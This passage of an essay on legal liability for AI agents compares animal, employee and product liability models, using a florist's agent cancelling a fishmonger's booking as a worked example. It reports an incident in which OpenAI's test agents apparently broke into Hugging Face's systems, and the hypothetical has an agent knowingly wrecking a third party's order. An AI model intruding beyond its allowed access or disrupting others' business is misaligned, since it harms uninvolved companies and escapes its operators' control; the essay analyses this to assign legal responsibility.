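Copying also changes the scale of the harm. Dogs bite independently of one another, so an insurer can predict roughly how many will bite in a year. A faulty update can make thousands of copies of an agent fail at once, producing more claims than a small developer or its insurer can pay. Putting down a dangerous dog ends the danger, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others in use, and a developer that has published the model for anyone to download cannot recall them.

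Finding out why one copy misbehaved can protect everyone who uses the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

When an AI agent causes harm from a distance, the culprit is harder to find. A person bitten in the street can usually see the dog and often its owner, whereas Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Dog law also has no rules for a chain of agents that each did a small part of the harm, because dogs cannot delegate tasks to other dogs.

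### When the loss is money

Dogs mostly cause physical harm, and strict liability for animals covers only that, including property damage. AI agents often cause purely financial loss, for which tort law allows much less recovery. Courts fear that allowing such claims would lead to an endless series of them. For example, if a road closure costs a restaurant an evening's revenue, its waiters also lose tips and taxi drivers lose fares. That fear is less convincing when an agent breaks into a single company.

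Objective standards do not solve this problem. The usual American rule, which Ayres and Balkin quote in a footnote, imposes a general duty of care on people who create a risk of physical harm. A careless operator who causes only financial loss may therefore not be liable.

Intentional wrongs are different because someone who deliberately disrupts another person's contract can be liable for the financial loss. Treating an agent's conduct as intentional could therefore matter most where the harm is financial.

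Suppose the florist's agent cancels the fishmonger's cold-storage booking and $2,000 of fish spoils. A restaurant that had ordered the fish closes for the night and loses $3,000 in profit. The florist was careful and had never known the agent to do this, but the developer had received several complaints about cancelled bookings. The table shows only the liability each model adds to negligence.

| Model | Does the florist pay for the fish? | Does the developer pay for the fish? | Does anyone pay the restaurant? |
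|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | No, because she did not know of the danger | Yes, if it counts as the agent's keeper | No |
| Employee | Yes, if she counts as the employer | Yes, if it counts as a second employer | Usually not |
| Product | No, because she only used the agent | Yes, if software is a product and the agent was defective | No |

The restaurant has its best chance of recovering its $3,000 under the employee model. If the booking stated that the fish was for the restaurant, and the agent read this and cancelled anyway, a court could find that the agent knowingly disrupted the restaurant's order. The restaurant could then recover the money, but only if the court also treated the agent's knowledge as the florist's. That would be harsh on a careful florist, who would have good reason to want the developer to pay part of the damages.

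Hugging Face would also do best under the employee model. The animal model would not cover its staff's time or its spending on security unless the attack had damaged its property. The product model would probably fail because OpenAI was running the agents in its own test and had not supplied them to anyone. But if OpenAI's human employees had broken in to improve the company's test results, a court could treat their knowledge as OpenAI's, and the hacking laws would let Hugging Face recover the cost of investigating the break-in. A court that treated the agents like employees could reach the same result.
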